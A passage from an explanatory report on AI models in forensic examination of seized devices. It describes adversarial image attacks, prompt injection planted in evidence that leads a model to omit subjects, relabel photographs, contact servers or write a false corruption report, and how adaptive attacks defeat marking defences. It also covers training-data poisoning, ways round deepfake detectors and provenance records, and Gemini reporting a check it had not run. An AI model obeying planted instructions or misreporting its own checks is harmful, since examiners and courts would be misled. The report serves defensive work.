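All 15 questions also come with the same altered picture, so rewording can't recover cars that are missing from the embedding. It should help more when the attack has only changed a close decision. The full method is also slow, taking 15.5 seconds per picture instead of 4.5, or 43 hours instead of 12.5 for 10,000 photographs.

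### Using instability as an alarm

A forensic laboratory may only need to identify which photographs require a person's attention, rather than repair altered ones automatically. Identifying them is easier, and the best recent results are for that task.

The defence that Malik and colleagues propose adds weak noise to a picture, then stronger noise, and measures how far the embedding moves each time. An altered picture often looks deceptively stable under weak noise and then shifts sharply under stronger noise. The warning signal is the relative increase:

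r = (movement under strong noise − movement under weak noise) / movement under weak noise

The software adds a second signal: how much slightly shifting, blurring or recolouring the picture changes the model's answer. Among pictures that the ordinary encoder classified correctly, the combined test flagged more than 99.9% of those altered by 8/255 and wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 photographs were altered, an examiner would have about 550 to open, including nearly all the altered ones.

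That is a manageable number. But Malik and colleagues made all the altered pictures before applying the defence, so the attackers never tried to keep the signal low. They also tested a CLIP encoder that the attackers could inspect, and pictures made to fool a different model might behave differently. For now, the alarm is most useful against people who don't know about it, and a photograph that doesn't trigger it may still have been altered.

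### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Randomised smoothing offers a proof that holds against every attacker, informed or not, as long as the alteration is small enough. Software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, has a classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common label and pB that of the runner-up, then no alteration with a total size below R can change the answer:

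R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. The total size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. With colour values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

R = (0.25/2)(1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

An attacker who shifts all 150,528 values of a small picture by 8/255 makes a total change of:

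√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

This is 38 times what the guarantee covers. Spread evenly over the picture, a total of 0.32 lets each value change by about a fifth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The guarantee would cover shifts of 8/255 only if the attacker changed no more than about 35 pixels.

More noise extends the guarantee, but only if the classifier can still recognise the picture. Extending it to 12.2 with the same two probabilities would require a σ of about 9.5, more than nine times the whole range from black to white, and nobody could recognise anything through that much noise. The proof doesn't cover alterations beyond R, so they may or may not succeed.

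Fu and colleagues use the same formula to prove that enough noise restores an altered picture's original label. Their proof assumes that the right label stays the most likely by a fixed margin at every noise level, which is hard to believe when the picture is almost pure static.

Kassis and colleagues add that certification requires thousands of noisy copies of each picture, which would take a lot of computation for a seized photo library. The formula also applies only to a choice among fixed labels, such as "car" and "no car", not to a paragraph of description.

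### One success in twenty attempts

A defence that stops 95% of attacks sounds strong until someone attacks repeatedly. If a suspect makes 20 independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

How much harm the attacks that get past the defence do depends on what a single success achieves. If someone alters 1,000 photographs of a car, about 50 will get past the defence, and the search will still find the other 950. But one planted note that works may be enough to make the model leave out a whole subject or contact a server.

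Attempts to deceive the model from one phone are rarely independent. Twenty copies of the same note will probably all fail or all work, so a suspect would do better to vary the wording. A randomised defence also gives an attacker extra chances, because a purifier that adds new noise each time may stop an altered picture in one run and miss it in the next. An examiner who repeats a search should therefore compare all the results rather than keep only the last one.

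### Marking evidence as untrusted

Cleaning images doesn't remove instructions planted in text files. A common defence against those is to tell the model which material to distrust. Breitinger and colleagues describe two versions. An examiner can add a standing instruction that everything in the case is third-party evidence and contains no orders. This is easy to do, but its effect varies. The software can instead wrap everything the forensic tools return in markers that label it as untrusted data, so the protection doesn't depend on an examiner remembering to add the instruction.

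The developers of one marking method reported that it reduced attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marker could imitate it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that marking held success to about 1% on a fixed set of attacks, but that more than 95% succeeded once the attackers adapted. Marking is still worth doing because many suspects will plant crude attacks, but a laboratory shouldn't rely on it to make a dangerous tool safe.

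Marking also does little against false claims, since a model can treat a statement as third-party evidence and still believe it. Detectors have the same weakness. DataSentinel, for example, gives the model a test instruction along with the suspicious material and raises an alarm if the model fails to carry it out. A false statement about what a photograph shows wouldn't stop the model from following the instruction, so DataSentinel wouldn't flag it.

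Breitinger and colleagues also suggest testing the whole set-up before it processes any evidence. The examiner plants a harmless instruction in a dummy case and checks whether the model follows it. The test must use the same model, software, standing instructions and connected tools as the real examination, because changing any of them can change the result. Repeating the test during casework could reveal that an update has made the system vulnerable.

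A failed test is a good reason to stop, but a passed test is weaker evidence that it is safe to continue. If 20 different test notes all fail to deceive the model, the true success rate for notes of that kind could be as high as 14% (at the 95% confidence level). Notes that a suspect has refined against the same product may succeed more often.

### Permissions and their limit

Permissions are more dependable than marking because ordinary software enforces them regardless of how the evidence affects the model's output. Breitinger and colleagues recommend several such restrictions, which follow the principle of least privilege, meaning that a program should have only the access its task requires.

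| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to the evidence | Changes to the case data | A false answer about the data |
| Writing only to one case folder, with a size limit and no overwriting | Damage to other files | A false note in that folder |
| Running the model in an isolated container | Access to the rest of the computer | Misuse of the case data inside the container |
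| No network, or a firewall that allows only named local services | Signals to the suspect | Attacks through the services that remain |
| Giving the model the original images | A false label that the image contradicts | Writing in the image and small pixel changes |

Working on a copy protects the original evidence, but a model with network access could still send the copy's contents elsewhere. Good design can also remove the temptation to give a model more permissions than it needs. With a small built-in tool for saving notes in the case folder, examiners would not need to attach a general-purpose one, and an administrator could disable the one-click option that approves every future action.

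Some failures don't require an attacker. In some runs, the model invented invalid search settings, and the connection to Autopsy returned all the data unfiltered and without an error message, which buried the relevant results. A tool that rejects invalid settings would have exposed the mistake.

Breitinger and colleagues tested only one measure in the table, access to the images. The argument for the other restrictions is based on how the attacks work. It is convincing for network isolation, since a request can't reach a server without a connection, but the researchers call for a systematic evaluation.

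Permissions cannot protect the model's conclusion because they govern actions, such as which folder the model may write to or which address it may contact. The same permissions apply whether the model reports that the case contains two photographs of rhinos or none. This is why the relabelling attack worked with every tool set to read-only.

Protecting the conclusion therefore requires checking the evidence in a second way that the planted text can't influence. An examiner could look at the photographs directly, or run a conventional image classifier that doesn't read notes. Breitinger and colleagues advise treating a model's output as "a hypothesis to verify rather than a finding to report".

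### Training data and shared stores

All these controls rely on the model having been sound when it arrived. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the data a model learns from, so the fault exists before anyone seizes a phone. A poisoned model might ignore any photograph that contains a particular symbol. Cleaning the photograph won't remove a plainly visible symbol, and network isolation won't help either.

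Jain and colleagues treat poisoning as one of four families of attack on multimodal models, and 11 of the 65 studies they compare in detail are about it. Breitinger and colleagues think a typical suspect couldn't carry out such an attack, because suspects don't have access to a vendor's training data. But suspects could influence the training data if a laboratory trained a model further on its own past cases, because suspects wrote much of that material.

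NIST's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also separates attacks by stage. It classes poisoning as an attack on training, and both altered inputs and instructions hidden in outside material as attacks on a model in use. A laboratory can use this distinction to assign responsibility. The vendor has to account for the training data, while the laboratory controls the evidence, the tools and any further training.

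In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cyber agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *AI Data Security*. It covers risks from the data supply chain, from maliciously modified data and from data that gradually changes. Its advice includes tracking where data came from, using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, encrypting data and restricting access to it. The guidance is general advice for organisations that build or run AI systems. Hashes and signatures can't show whether a suspect's files were false to begin with.

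A planted note can affect other cases even if no model is trained on it, because some systems save documents or earlier findings in a searchable collection and pass relevant passages to the model later. If cases share that collection, the model may retrieve a note planted on one phone during an unrelated investigation, where nobody knows about the first suspect. Breitinger and colleagues ran their demonstrations without memory shared between cases, so they didn't measure this risk. The simplest precaution is a separate collection for each case, which only the people working on that case can open. A laboratory that needs shared reference material can keep it in a collection that neither the model nor the evidence software can write to.

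### Outside services and logs

A laboratory can avoid sending evidence to a commercial model by running a small model itself, but small models were easier to mislead with plain notes than larger ones. Using a commercial service sends private messages and photographs outside the laboratory and rules out complete network isolation, since the firewall must allow at least one outside connection. The laboratory then depends on the company's rules about who can read the files and how long it keeps them. The company may also shrink the images or replace the model without the examiner noticing.

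For sensitive material, a local model with few permissions is usually safer, provided that an examiner checks its conclusions. An outside model is easier to justify when the material isn't confidential or when the laboratory can remove the confidential parts. In either case, the software that sends the question should handle the connection, and the model itself doesn't need a tool for opening web addresses.

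A laboratory should log the exact version of any model it uses, the settings (including any "thinking" mode), the full prompt and the full output. For images, the log should include the file the model received after any shrinking or cleaning. For a model with tools, the log should also record each action, what the model had read beforehand, and who approved the action.

The model must not be able to write to this log. In the demonstration with the false corruption report, a separate log of actions would have shown that the model wrote the file itself, just after reading a note from the suspect's disk.

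## Checking whether an image is authentic

A log can show which photograph a model received, but not whether a car shown in it ever existed. An examiner can investigate that by inspecting the picture for signs that software made it, or by verifying a record of where the file came from. An examiner can inspect any picture, but inspection often gives the wrong answer. A record can be much stronger evidence, but most pictures on a seized phone won't have one.

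### What a detector measures

People do little better than guess when judging good AI-generated faces, so examiners often turn to software. A detector measures statistical traces that image generators leave in the pixels. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some detectors learn these traces from large collections of real and generated pictures. Others learn to separate real from generated pictures using the embeddings that a general-purpose encoder produces.

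A method called AEROBLADE needs no training of its own. Many generators compose a picture in a compressed form and then use a network, the decoder, to turn it into pixels. The software compresses the suspect picture with the encoder of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, rebuilds it with the decoder and measures how much it has changed:

score = −distance(x, decoder(encoder(x)))

A picture that came from a similar decoder should be almost unchanged after encoding and decoding, so its score is close to zero. A camera photograph usually contains fine detail that the decoder can't reproduce, so it scores lower.

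Detectors of this type still require a choice of how to measure the distance. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested one on 800 photographs and 700 generated pictures. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Changing only the network that measures the distance raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.825. Strong JPEG compression improved the result slightly with the first network and worsened it with the second. A score therefore depends on the software's settings as well as the picture, so a laboratory that reports a score needs to record both.

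### What "86% fake" means

In *86% fake*, Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon (2026) discuss a tool that gives an 86% likelihood that a video is a deepfake. They object that such scores come without alternative explanations, although compression, later processing or natural oddities in the lighting may have contributed to the score. In traditional digital forensics, an examiner who calls something likely has to give the supporting evidence.

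It is also easy to mistake the score for the chance that this particular video is fake. That chance depends on how common fakes are among the items tested. Suppose a court receives 1,000 exhibits, of which 20 are fake, and a detector finds 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items:

fakes flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18

genuine items flagged: 980 × 0.05 = 49

share of flags that are right: 18 / (18 + 49) = 18/67 ≈ 27%

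Nearly three in four flags are wrong, though the detector's error rates sound low. An exhibit it doesn't flag is very probably genuine, since only two of the 933 unflagged exhibits are fake. If half of the exhibits were fake, about 95% of the detector's flags would be right. A flag is therefore more likely to be right when an examiner tests one photograph because a witness has contradicted it than when an examiner scans a whole phone.

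The same reasoning applies to the 86%. Suppose the developer checked the score on a collection that was half fake, and 86% of the items with that score really were fake. Fakes were then 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1, times as common as genuine items at that score. Among the court's exhibits, where the odds of a fake start at 20 to 980:

odds after the test = (20/980) × 6.1 ≈ 0.125

That is a probability of about 11%. Many developers don't check their scores even this carefully, and then "86%" may mean only that the software's output was above the 50% cut-off.

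### Fakes that people have shared

Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors and models on pictures that had circulated online as evidence for a claim or in openly AI-made campaigns. They collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers identified the fakes from creators' admissions, original photographs, visible generation marks and published investigations, without using detectors. This is a good precedent for investigators.

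Ten of the 24 were conventional detectors, which output only a score. All ten did worse than on older test collections. PE-518, which the team built itself, had one of the steepest drops. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of photographs accepted) fell from 95% on eight older collections to 61%, when guessing would score 50%. The table applies some of the measured error rates to the court's 1,000 exhibits.

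| Detector | Type | Fakes found, of 20 | Genuine items flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General vision-language model | 12 | 15 | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | General vision-language model | 11 | 31 | 27% |
| UniGenDet | Specialist vision-language model | 9 | 94 | 9% |
| FakeVLM | Specialist vision-language model | 13 | 485 | 3% |
| PE-518 | Conventional detector | 5 | 17 | 21% |
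| B-Free | Conventional detector | 7 | 31 | 19% |

General models did best on average, although they weren't built for this task. Part of their advantage may not carry over to a private forgery on a suspect's seized phone, which would not be in their training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this data may have included some of the test pictures.

Using several detectors has limited benefit. For 37% of the fakes, at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors judged the image real. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that every conventional detector missed. But treating an image as fake whenever either of two detectors flags it also combines their false alarms. Pairing a conventional detector with a general model improved on the general model alone in only 35 of 80 combinations.

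Small edits to real photographs were the hardest to detect. In one Chinese case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 accepted the original and rejected the edited version. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most of the 24 accepted both pictures. This is a serious weakness for courts, because a forger may only need to change one object in a real photograph.

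### New generators and ordinary photographs

In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) estimate that the company's own detectors could be roughly 95% accurate on images that come from known generators and haven't been manipulated to fool the software. Those two conditions explain much of the gap between this estimate and Yu and colleagues' results.

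Detectors perform worse on images from new generators, which leave traces that differ from those in the training data. *REALIS* (2026) compared several groups of generated pictures with the same set of real photographs, so any difference in scores came from the generated pictures. The average AUROC fell from about 0.86 on the ordinary test pictures to about 0.75 on a harder set from newer open and commercial generators.

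Training data also affects how often a detector flags genuine photographs. *SSAFE* (2026) trained the same detector design on four collections of pictures, then tested it on photographs from recent smartphones and photo-sharing sites. It correctly accepted 98.3% of them with the best training collection, but only 29.7% with the worst. At the lower rate, it would flag about 690 of the court's 980 genuine exhibits. The best collection was also the smallest, at 10,000 pictures, so a vendor's claim to have a large training set is not a good reason to trust its detector.

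Compression removes some of the fine traces that detectors rely on. A picture sent through several chat apps may be compressed and resized each time. Earlier tests mostly applied one such step at a time, so *GlobalForge* (2026) introduces a test that chains them together. Developers can recover some of the lost accuracy by training detectors on matched clean and degraded copies of pictures. In *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), this raised accuracy on JPEG-compressed pictures by 16 to 18 percentage points and lowered it on clean ones by 0.9 points.

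Enhancing a face can hide a fake even when nobody intends to deceive. Saeed, Ul Haq and Malik (2025), in *Realism to Deception*, applied six enhancement methods to collections of deepfake videos and tested six detectors. In the worst cases, basic filters defeated detection 65% of the time and enhancement with generative networks did so 75% of the time. An examiner who sharpens a doubtful face before testing it may therefore erase the evidence, so the detector should receive the original file.

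An image correctly flagged for AI involvement may still show a real event. Yu and colleagues told the general models to count AI enhancement as AI involvement, along with generation and editing. Young and colleagues expect cosmetic and substantive changes to become harder to tell apart as phones apply AI to most pictures. A report should specify what the software found, because "AI-edited" could mean that the sky was smoothed or that a car was removed.

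### Fooling the detector

A forger can also attack a detector. Young and colleagues cite research in which attacks reduced the share of deepfakes that detectors caught to below 70%, and sometimes below 30%. In Microsoft's own experiments, one attack succeeded 41% of the time before the team trained the detector on the attackers' pictures, and 2% afterwards. The team expects such training to stop less sophisticated attackers, but new attacks quickly defeated other defences against pixel changes.

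Some attacks exploit a detector that works correctly. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can use an image generator to make a close copy. The detector correctly flags the copy as synthetic, and the person presents that result as evidence against the original.

Young and colleagues recommend giving only trusted partners access to detectors and withholding the scores, because an attacker can use the scores to refine a fake. In a criminal case, these restrictions conflict with the defence's need to test the detector. They also note that errors by the best detectors may do the most harm, because people trust those detectors most.

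Some people in the industry expect detection to fail altogether. In October 2026, Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the US committee drafting a court rule on fabricated evidence that she doesn't believe a scientific method for detecting AI images will exist, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa rightly treats this as a prediction rather than proof. Anderson's work at OpenAI includes provenance records, the main alternative to detection.

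### Reasons that don't match the pixels

A vision-language model can explain its verdict in words instead of giving only a score, but the explanation may have little to do with traces of generation. Yu and colleagues showed models a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi classified it as fake, and its explanation listed irregular letters and flames but also the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT classified the same picture as real, and its explanation described the lighting and terrain as consistent with a real fire. Both explanations sound like visual analysis, but Kimi's relied partly on knowledge of the news.

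The models also used labels around the pictures. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues tested both the original post and a version cropped to just the picture. Cropping helped most conventional detectors but reduced the share of fakes that GPT-5.6 Sol caught from 62% to 34%. In one case, GPT rejected a picture of a train because of a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Without the watermark, it accepted the picture as plausible news footage.

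It is sensible for a model to read a watermark, as an examiner would, but a model that relies on labels might also be misled by a false one, as models were by the sticky notes. An examiner can check for this by giving the model the picture with and without its surroundings and comparing both its verdicts and its reasons. The examiner can look in the picture for any visual detail given as a reason, such as a distorted letter, but reasons that concern the event need checking against other sources.

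### One photograph through a provenance record

An examiner can check a record that the camera made instead of looking for signs of fabrication. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its records are also called Content Credentials. For example, a witness might photograph the parked car with a camera that supports the standard.

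At capture, the camera writes a list of statements, which C2PA calls assertions, about the device, the time and perhaps the location. It then computes a hash of the image and signs the hash and the assertions together:

signature = Sign(private key, assertions + hash(image))

Only the holder of the private key can produce this signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A certificate attached to the record identifies the key's holder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the whole package a manifest.

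Suppose the witness then crops the photograph in editing software that supports C2PA. The crop changes the hash, so the software writes a new manifest that contains the new hash, lists the crop and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history. The software then signs the new manifest with its own key.

To verify the photograph, an examiner's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It checks the signature, then whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, for instance because someone misused the key.

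Verification shows that the signed statements haven't changed since signing. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that verification can't reveal events nobody recorded or establish that the scene was genuine. For example, the record would be just as valid if the car in the image were a prop.

### Why a missing record proves nothing

The people and companies that make a picture choose whether to attach a record, and a screenshot, a re-encoding or an upload to most platforms removes it. A photograph the witness sent to a friend through a chat app may therefore arrive with no record. Forgers can strip records too, so a missing record does not show whether a photograph is genuine or fake.

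A provenance record that doesn't match its image is weak evidence of tampering. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that recompressing an image invalidates its hash even if the image looks the same. An examiner who finds a mismatch should try to obtain an earlier copy before concluding that anyone changed the content.

As records become more common, jurors may get used to photographs with a valid signature and start to distrust those without one, which would disadvantage people with older phones. Young and colleagues warn that genuine media without records could lose credibility in this way.

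### Valid signatures on false pictures

In September 2025, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a flaw in the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure function that let the camera put a valid signature on a picture it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) shows an example, an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that Horshack did this without breaking the cryptography.

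Nikon paused the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The revocation should have made verification software reject the forgeries. But in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report that when they checked a forgery months later, Adobe's tool still reported its signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The C2PA specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, because a check can reveal which pictures someone is looking at.

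Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses that matter for an alibi. They replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed picture, and verification tools displayed the new date without a warning. They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone leaves location data unsigned so that people can remove it for privacy, and the tool the researchers used displayed the false location without detecting the change. A photograph could therefore pass verification with the wrong time or place, which may be the only facts in dispute.

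Records can also expire before a case reaches court. A signed picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. An examiner should therefore verify a record when the evidence arrives and save the result.

The team concludes that C2PA is promising but not yet fit for uses such as legal evidence. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, include some of the team's recommendations, but the team found that version 2.4 fixed nothing further. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has more reason to defend it, yet Young and colleagues also conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence records without secure hardware. They note that version 2.3 allows certificates to include how secure the signing device is.

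A camera app's high security rating doesn't prove that a picture is authentic either. The Pixel Camera app has the highest rating that C2PA currently defines, but *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated picture with a valid signature from the app. The signing key had never left the phone's secure chip, but someone who controls the rest of the phone can have the chip sign a false picture. Buchanan adds that governments and phone-forensics companies are among those who can take that control. In a disputed case, the defence could reasonably ask who had access to the phone before the picture's first known copy.

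### Signing at the sensor

In September 2026, Apple announced Apple Reference Image, a different system for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) criticises existing systems for signing a picture only after the phone has processed it, which gives someone time to substitute a different one. In Apple's system, the camera sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives it.

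Raw sensor data isn't a viewable picture, so the phone sends this "digital negative" to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers to be developed. In *Apple Reference Image*, Tsai (2026) quotes Apple as saying that experts can inspect the software that does this. Apple itself then signs the finished picture, so outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Apple can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor.

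Apple also uses signed time tokens to narrow down when a picture was taken. The phone collects a token about every 15 minutes and requests another after the shot. If the last token before the shot is from 14:00 and the next is from 14:09, the picture was taken between those times. The interval would presumably be much longer for a phone without a connection.

This design should prevent substitutions like those behind the Nikon and Pixel forgeries, but nobody has had long to attack it. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS welcomes the design but notes unanswered questions. WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy photography about fifteen years ago. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected that someone could photograph a screen.

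A forger who displays a fake car park on a good monitor and photographs it gets a valid signature, because the sensor did capture those pixels. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks for this by measuring depth to verify that the camera was facing a three-dimensional subject. This should make it much harder to pass off a flat screen as a real scene, but it can't detect a staged scene, such as a prop gun on a real table.

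### Proving an edit without trusting the editor

A court may need an edited picture, such as one with a child's face blurred. Editing invalidates the camera's signature, and a C2PA edit history is then reliable only if the editing software records the edits accurately. VerITAS, a research system from 2024, removes the need to trust the software by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

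Let x be the original photograph, s the camera's signature on it and y the edited version. The editor publishes y with a proof of this statement:

there is an x such that s is a valid signature on x, and y = f(x)

Here f is a permitted edit, such as a particular crop or blur. Anyone can check the proof against the camera's public key without seeing the original image x. The jury could know that the only change was a blur over one region, while the child's face stays private. Someone who used an AI tool to add a weapon elsewhere in the picture could not produce a valid proof, because no permitted edit turns the signed original into that image.

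The drawback is that producing the proof takes far more computation than making the edit, though checking the proof is quick. A 30-megapixel photograph has 90 million colour values, and the proof has to cover the signature on all of them as well as the edit. That much computation may be acceptable for a few important exhibits, but not for every picture in a phone's library.

The proof also can't show that the camera signed a real photograph or that the edit isn't misleading. If a flawed camera signed an AI-generated image of a pug, a proof that someone cropped the image correctly would still be valid. A permitted crop could remove the knife from a photograph of a fight. The opposing side may therefore still need access to the original.

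### Watermarks mark AI output

A watermark from an AI company identifies a picture as AI output but doesn't certify that a photo came from a camera. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's version, in which an encoder adds a faint pattern to the pixels of a finished AI picture and a matching decoder can find it later. Because the pattern is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot that would remove a C2PA record. In July 2026, SynthID exposed a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had screenshotted and reshared it, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

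The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a picture is authentic, since a forger can use a generator that doesn't add one. Google's public checking site covers only tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*).

Positive results may also be wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool flagged five pictures shared by politicians as AI-made or AI-edited, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

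Some errors come from the chatbot that reports the detector's result. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini to check one picture several times. Gemini first reported a SynthID watermark, then called the picture an authentic photograph without running the check, and finally ran it and reported that Google's AI had not made the picture. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini could mix up results within one chat. When Novak tested an entirely AI-generated picture of two politicians with the McDonald's character Grimace, Gemini answered that only Grimace was fake. An investigator should therefore record the detector's own output rather than a chatbot's description of it.

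People can also remove watermarks. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that SynthID resisted one older attack but failed badly against stronger ones. This result is less certain because the test used only 20 pictures and relied on Gemini, which makes mistakes, to check whether the watermark was still there. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) tested other systems and found that adding a second watermark often destroyed the first, which lets whoever added the second plausibly claim to have made the picture.

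That study shows how one mark can replace another. Adding an AI watermark to a genuine photograph could do a different harm by making the photograph appear synthetic. Young and colleagues call attempts to reverse an image's apparent origin "reversal" attacks. A suspect might use one to discredit a damaging photograph. An AI watermark is therefore a reason to look for an earlier copy of the image, but it doesn't prove that the pictured event never happened.

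Combining watermarks with C2PA records can help. If someone strips the record from an image file, an identifier in the watermark can lead back to a stored copy. Young and colleagues consider this link the most promising route to reliable verification. The two can also conflict, as when a valid record describes a picture as a photograph but the watermark identifies it as AI output. The conflict doesn't show which is right, but it gives the examiner something specific to investigate.

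### What is in use in late 2026

Provenance records are now available in ordinary products. Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony opened its verification service to individual photographers in December 2026, for a licence fee. The service covers still pictures but not video. Apple's system works only on the main camera of its two most expensive new phones, and photographers have to turn it on.

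More people can now also check records. Google Messages on Android has displayed them since around September 2026, but Sood (2026) stresses in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the feature doesn't show whether a picture is real. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini checks both Content Credentials and SynthID.

Watermarks have spread further than signatures because the companies that run generators can add them without any action by users. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reported over 20 billion items with a SynthID watermark, before OpenAI joined the programme in May 2026. An examiner is therefore more likely to find a watermark on a careless forgery than a signature on an authentic photograph.

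### An authentic picture can still mislead a model

A model can misread an image even when its origin has been verified. If someone photographs a clock beside a sticky note that reads "taxi", the camera's signature will be valid, but a model may still report a taxi. The signature establishes where the file came from and does not affect how the model's encoder represents the image.

A signature made after an adversarial change certifies the changed file. Suppose a suspect alters a photograph of a car park so that models describe it as a beach. If the camera signed the original, the altered file no longer matches the signed hash, and verification will expose the change. But the suspect can remove the camera's signed record and sign the altered picture with other software. The new signature is valid and the new hash matches, so the picture passes verification even though models still describe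 it as a beach.

A laboratory that shrinks or cleans a photograph before giving it to a model also changes the file's hash, so the examiner should verify the record on the original file first.

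## Validating AI output and admitting it in court

Prosecutors who want to rely on a model's reading of a number plate need a validation study showing that the model can read plates like that one, even if the photograph's origin has also been verified.

### What a validation study must show

Suppose a laboratory wants to use a model to read number plates in footage from petrol stations. It first needs footage with known plates, so staff might drive cars whose plates they have noted past the cameras. Footage from old cases is a poor substitute, because the police may have misread the plate they relied on.

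The test footage must also resemble the footage in the case, with similar cameras, distances, light and compression. Under draft guidance for US federal judges in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a judge would consider whether anyone had validated the system in conditions close enough to those of the case, and whether its training data represented the population involved.

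The study should report wrong answers and refusals separately. A model that reads 90 out of 100 plates correctly and gives no answer for the other ten is much safer than one that gives wrong answers for those ten.

The number of tests limits what the laboratory can claim. If a model makes no errors in n independent tests, the highest error rate p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is given by:

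(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 60 plates, p is about 4.9%, so a model with a perfect score could still be wrong about one time in 20. For 300 plates, p is about 1%. The tests also have to be independent, so 300 frames of the same car don't count as 300 tests.

The result applies only to the software version and settings the laboratory tested. In the study of fractures, three models changed some of their answers to the same X-rays within a month. The draft guidance would have judges ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. It doesn't specifically mention software versions, so a judge would need to ask about those too.

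Finally, someone without a stake in the product should repeat the study. The guidance mentions evaluation independent of the developer, and whether the evaluators and the opposing party can get access to the system, for example through a research licence. If a vendor forbids outside testing, the system's error rate is hard to check.

Even a good validation study only covers the method in general, so the laboratory also has to show that it used the method in the same way in this case. If an examiner first sharpened the footage with a generative tool, a study of unsharpened footage doesn't apply.

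### Reliability and authenticity

The US Federal Rules of Evidence treat reliability (whether the method is sound) separately from authenticity (whether an item is what someone says it is), and set a different standard of proof for each.

Rule 702 covers the reliability of expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The judge must find each of these more likely than not. Many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury, so a 2023 amendment wrote that standard into the rule.

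Rule 901 covers authenticity and is much easier to satisfy. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. A witness who recognises the petrol station and the people in the footage will often be enough.

An item can pass one test and fail the other. The model's reading of a plate may be a guess even though the footage is genuine, or correct even though somebody fabricated the footage.

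Rule 702 may not apply when nobody offers the AI output as expert testimony. A police officer could run a face recognition search and testify to the result without knowing how the software works. Rule 902(13) also lets a party authenticate a computer's output with a written certificate, but the certificate doesn't establish that the output is correct. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, writes that Rule 702 is "not clearly applicable" in these situations.

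States have their own evidence rules. The courts in Puloka's case and *Matter of Weber*, for example, used the Frye standard of general acceptance.

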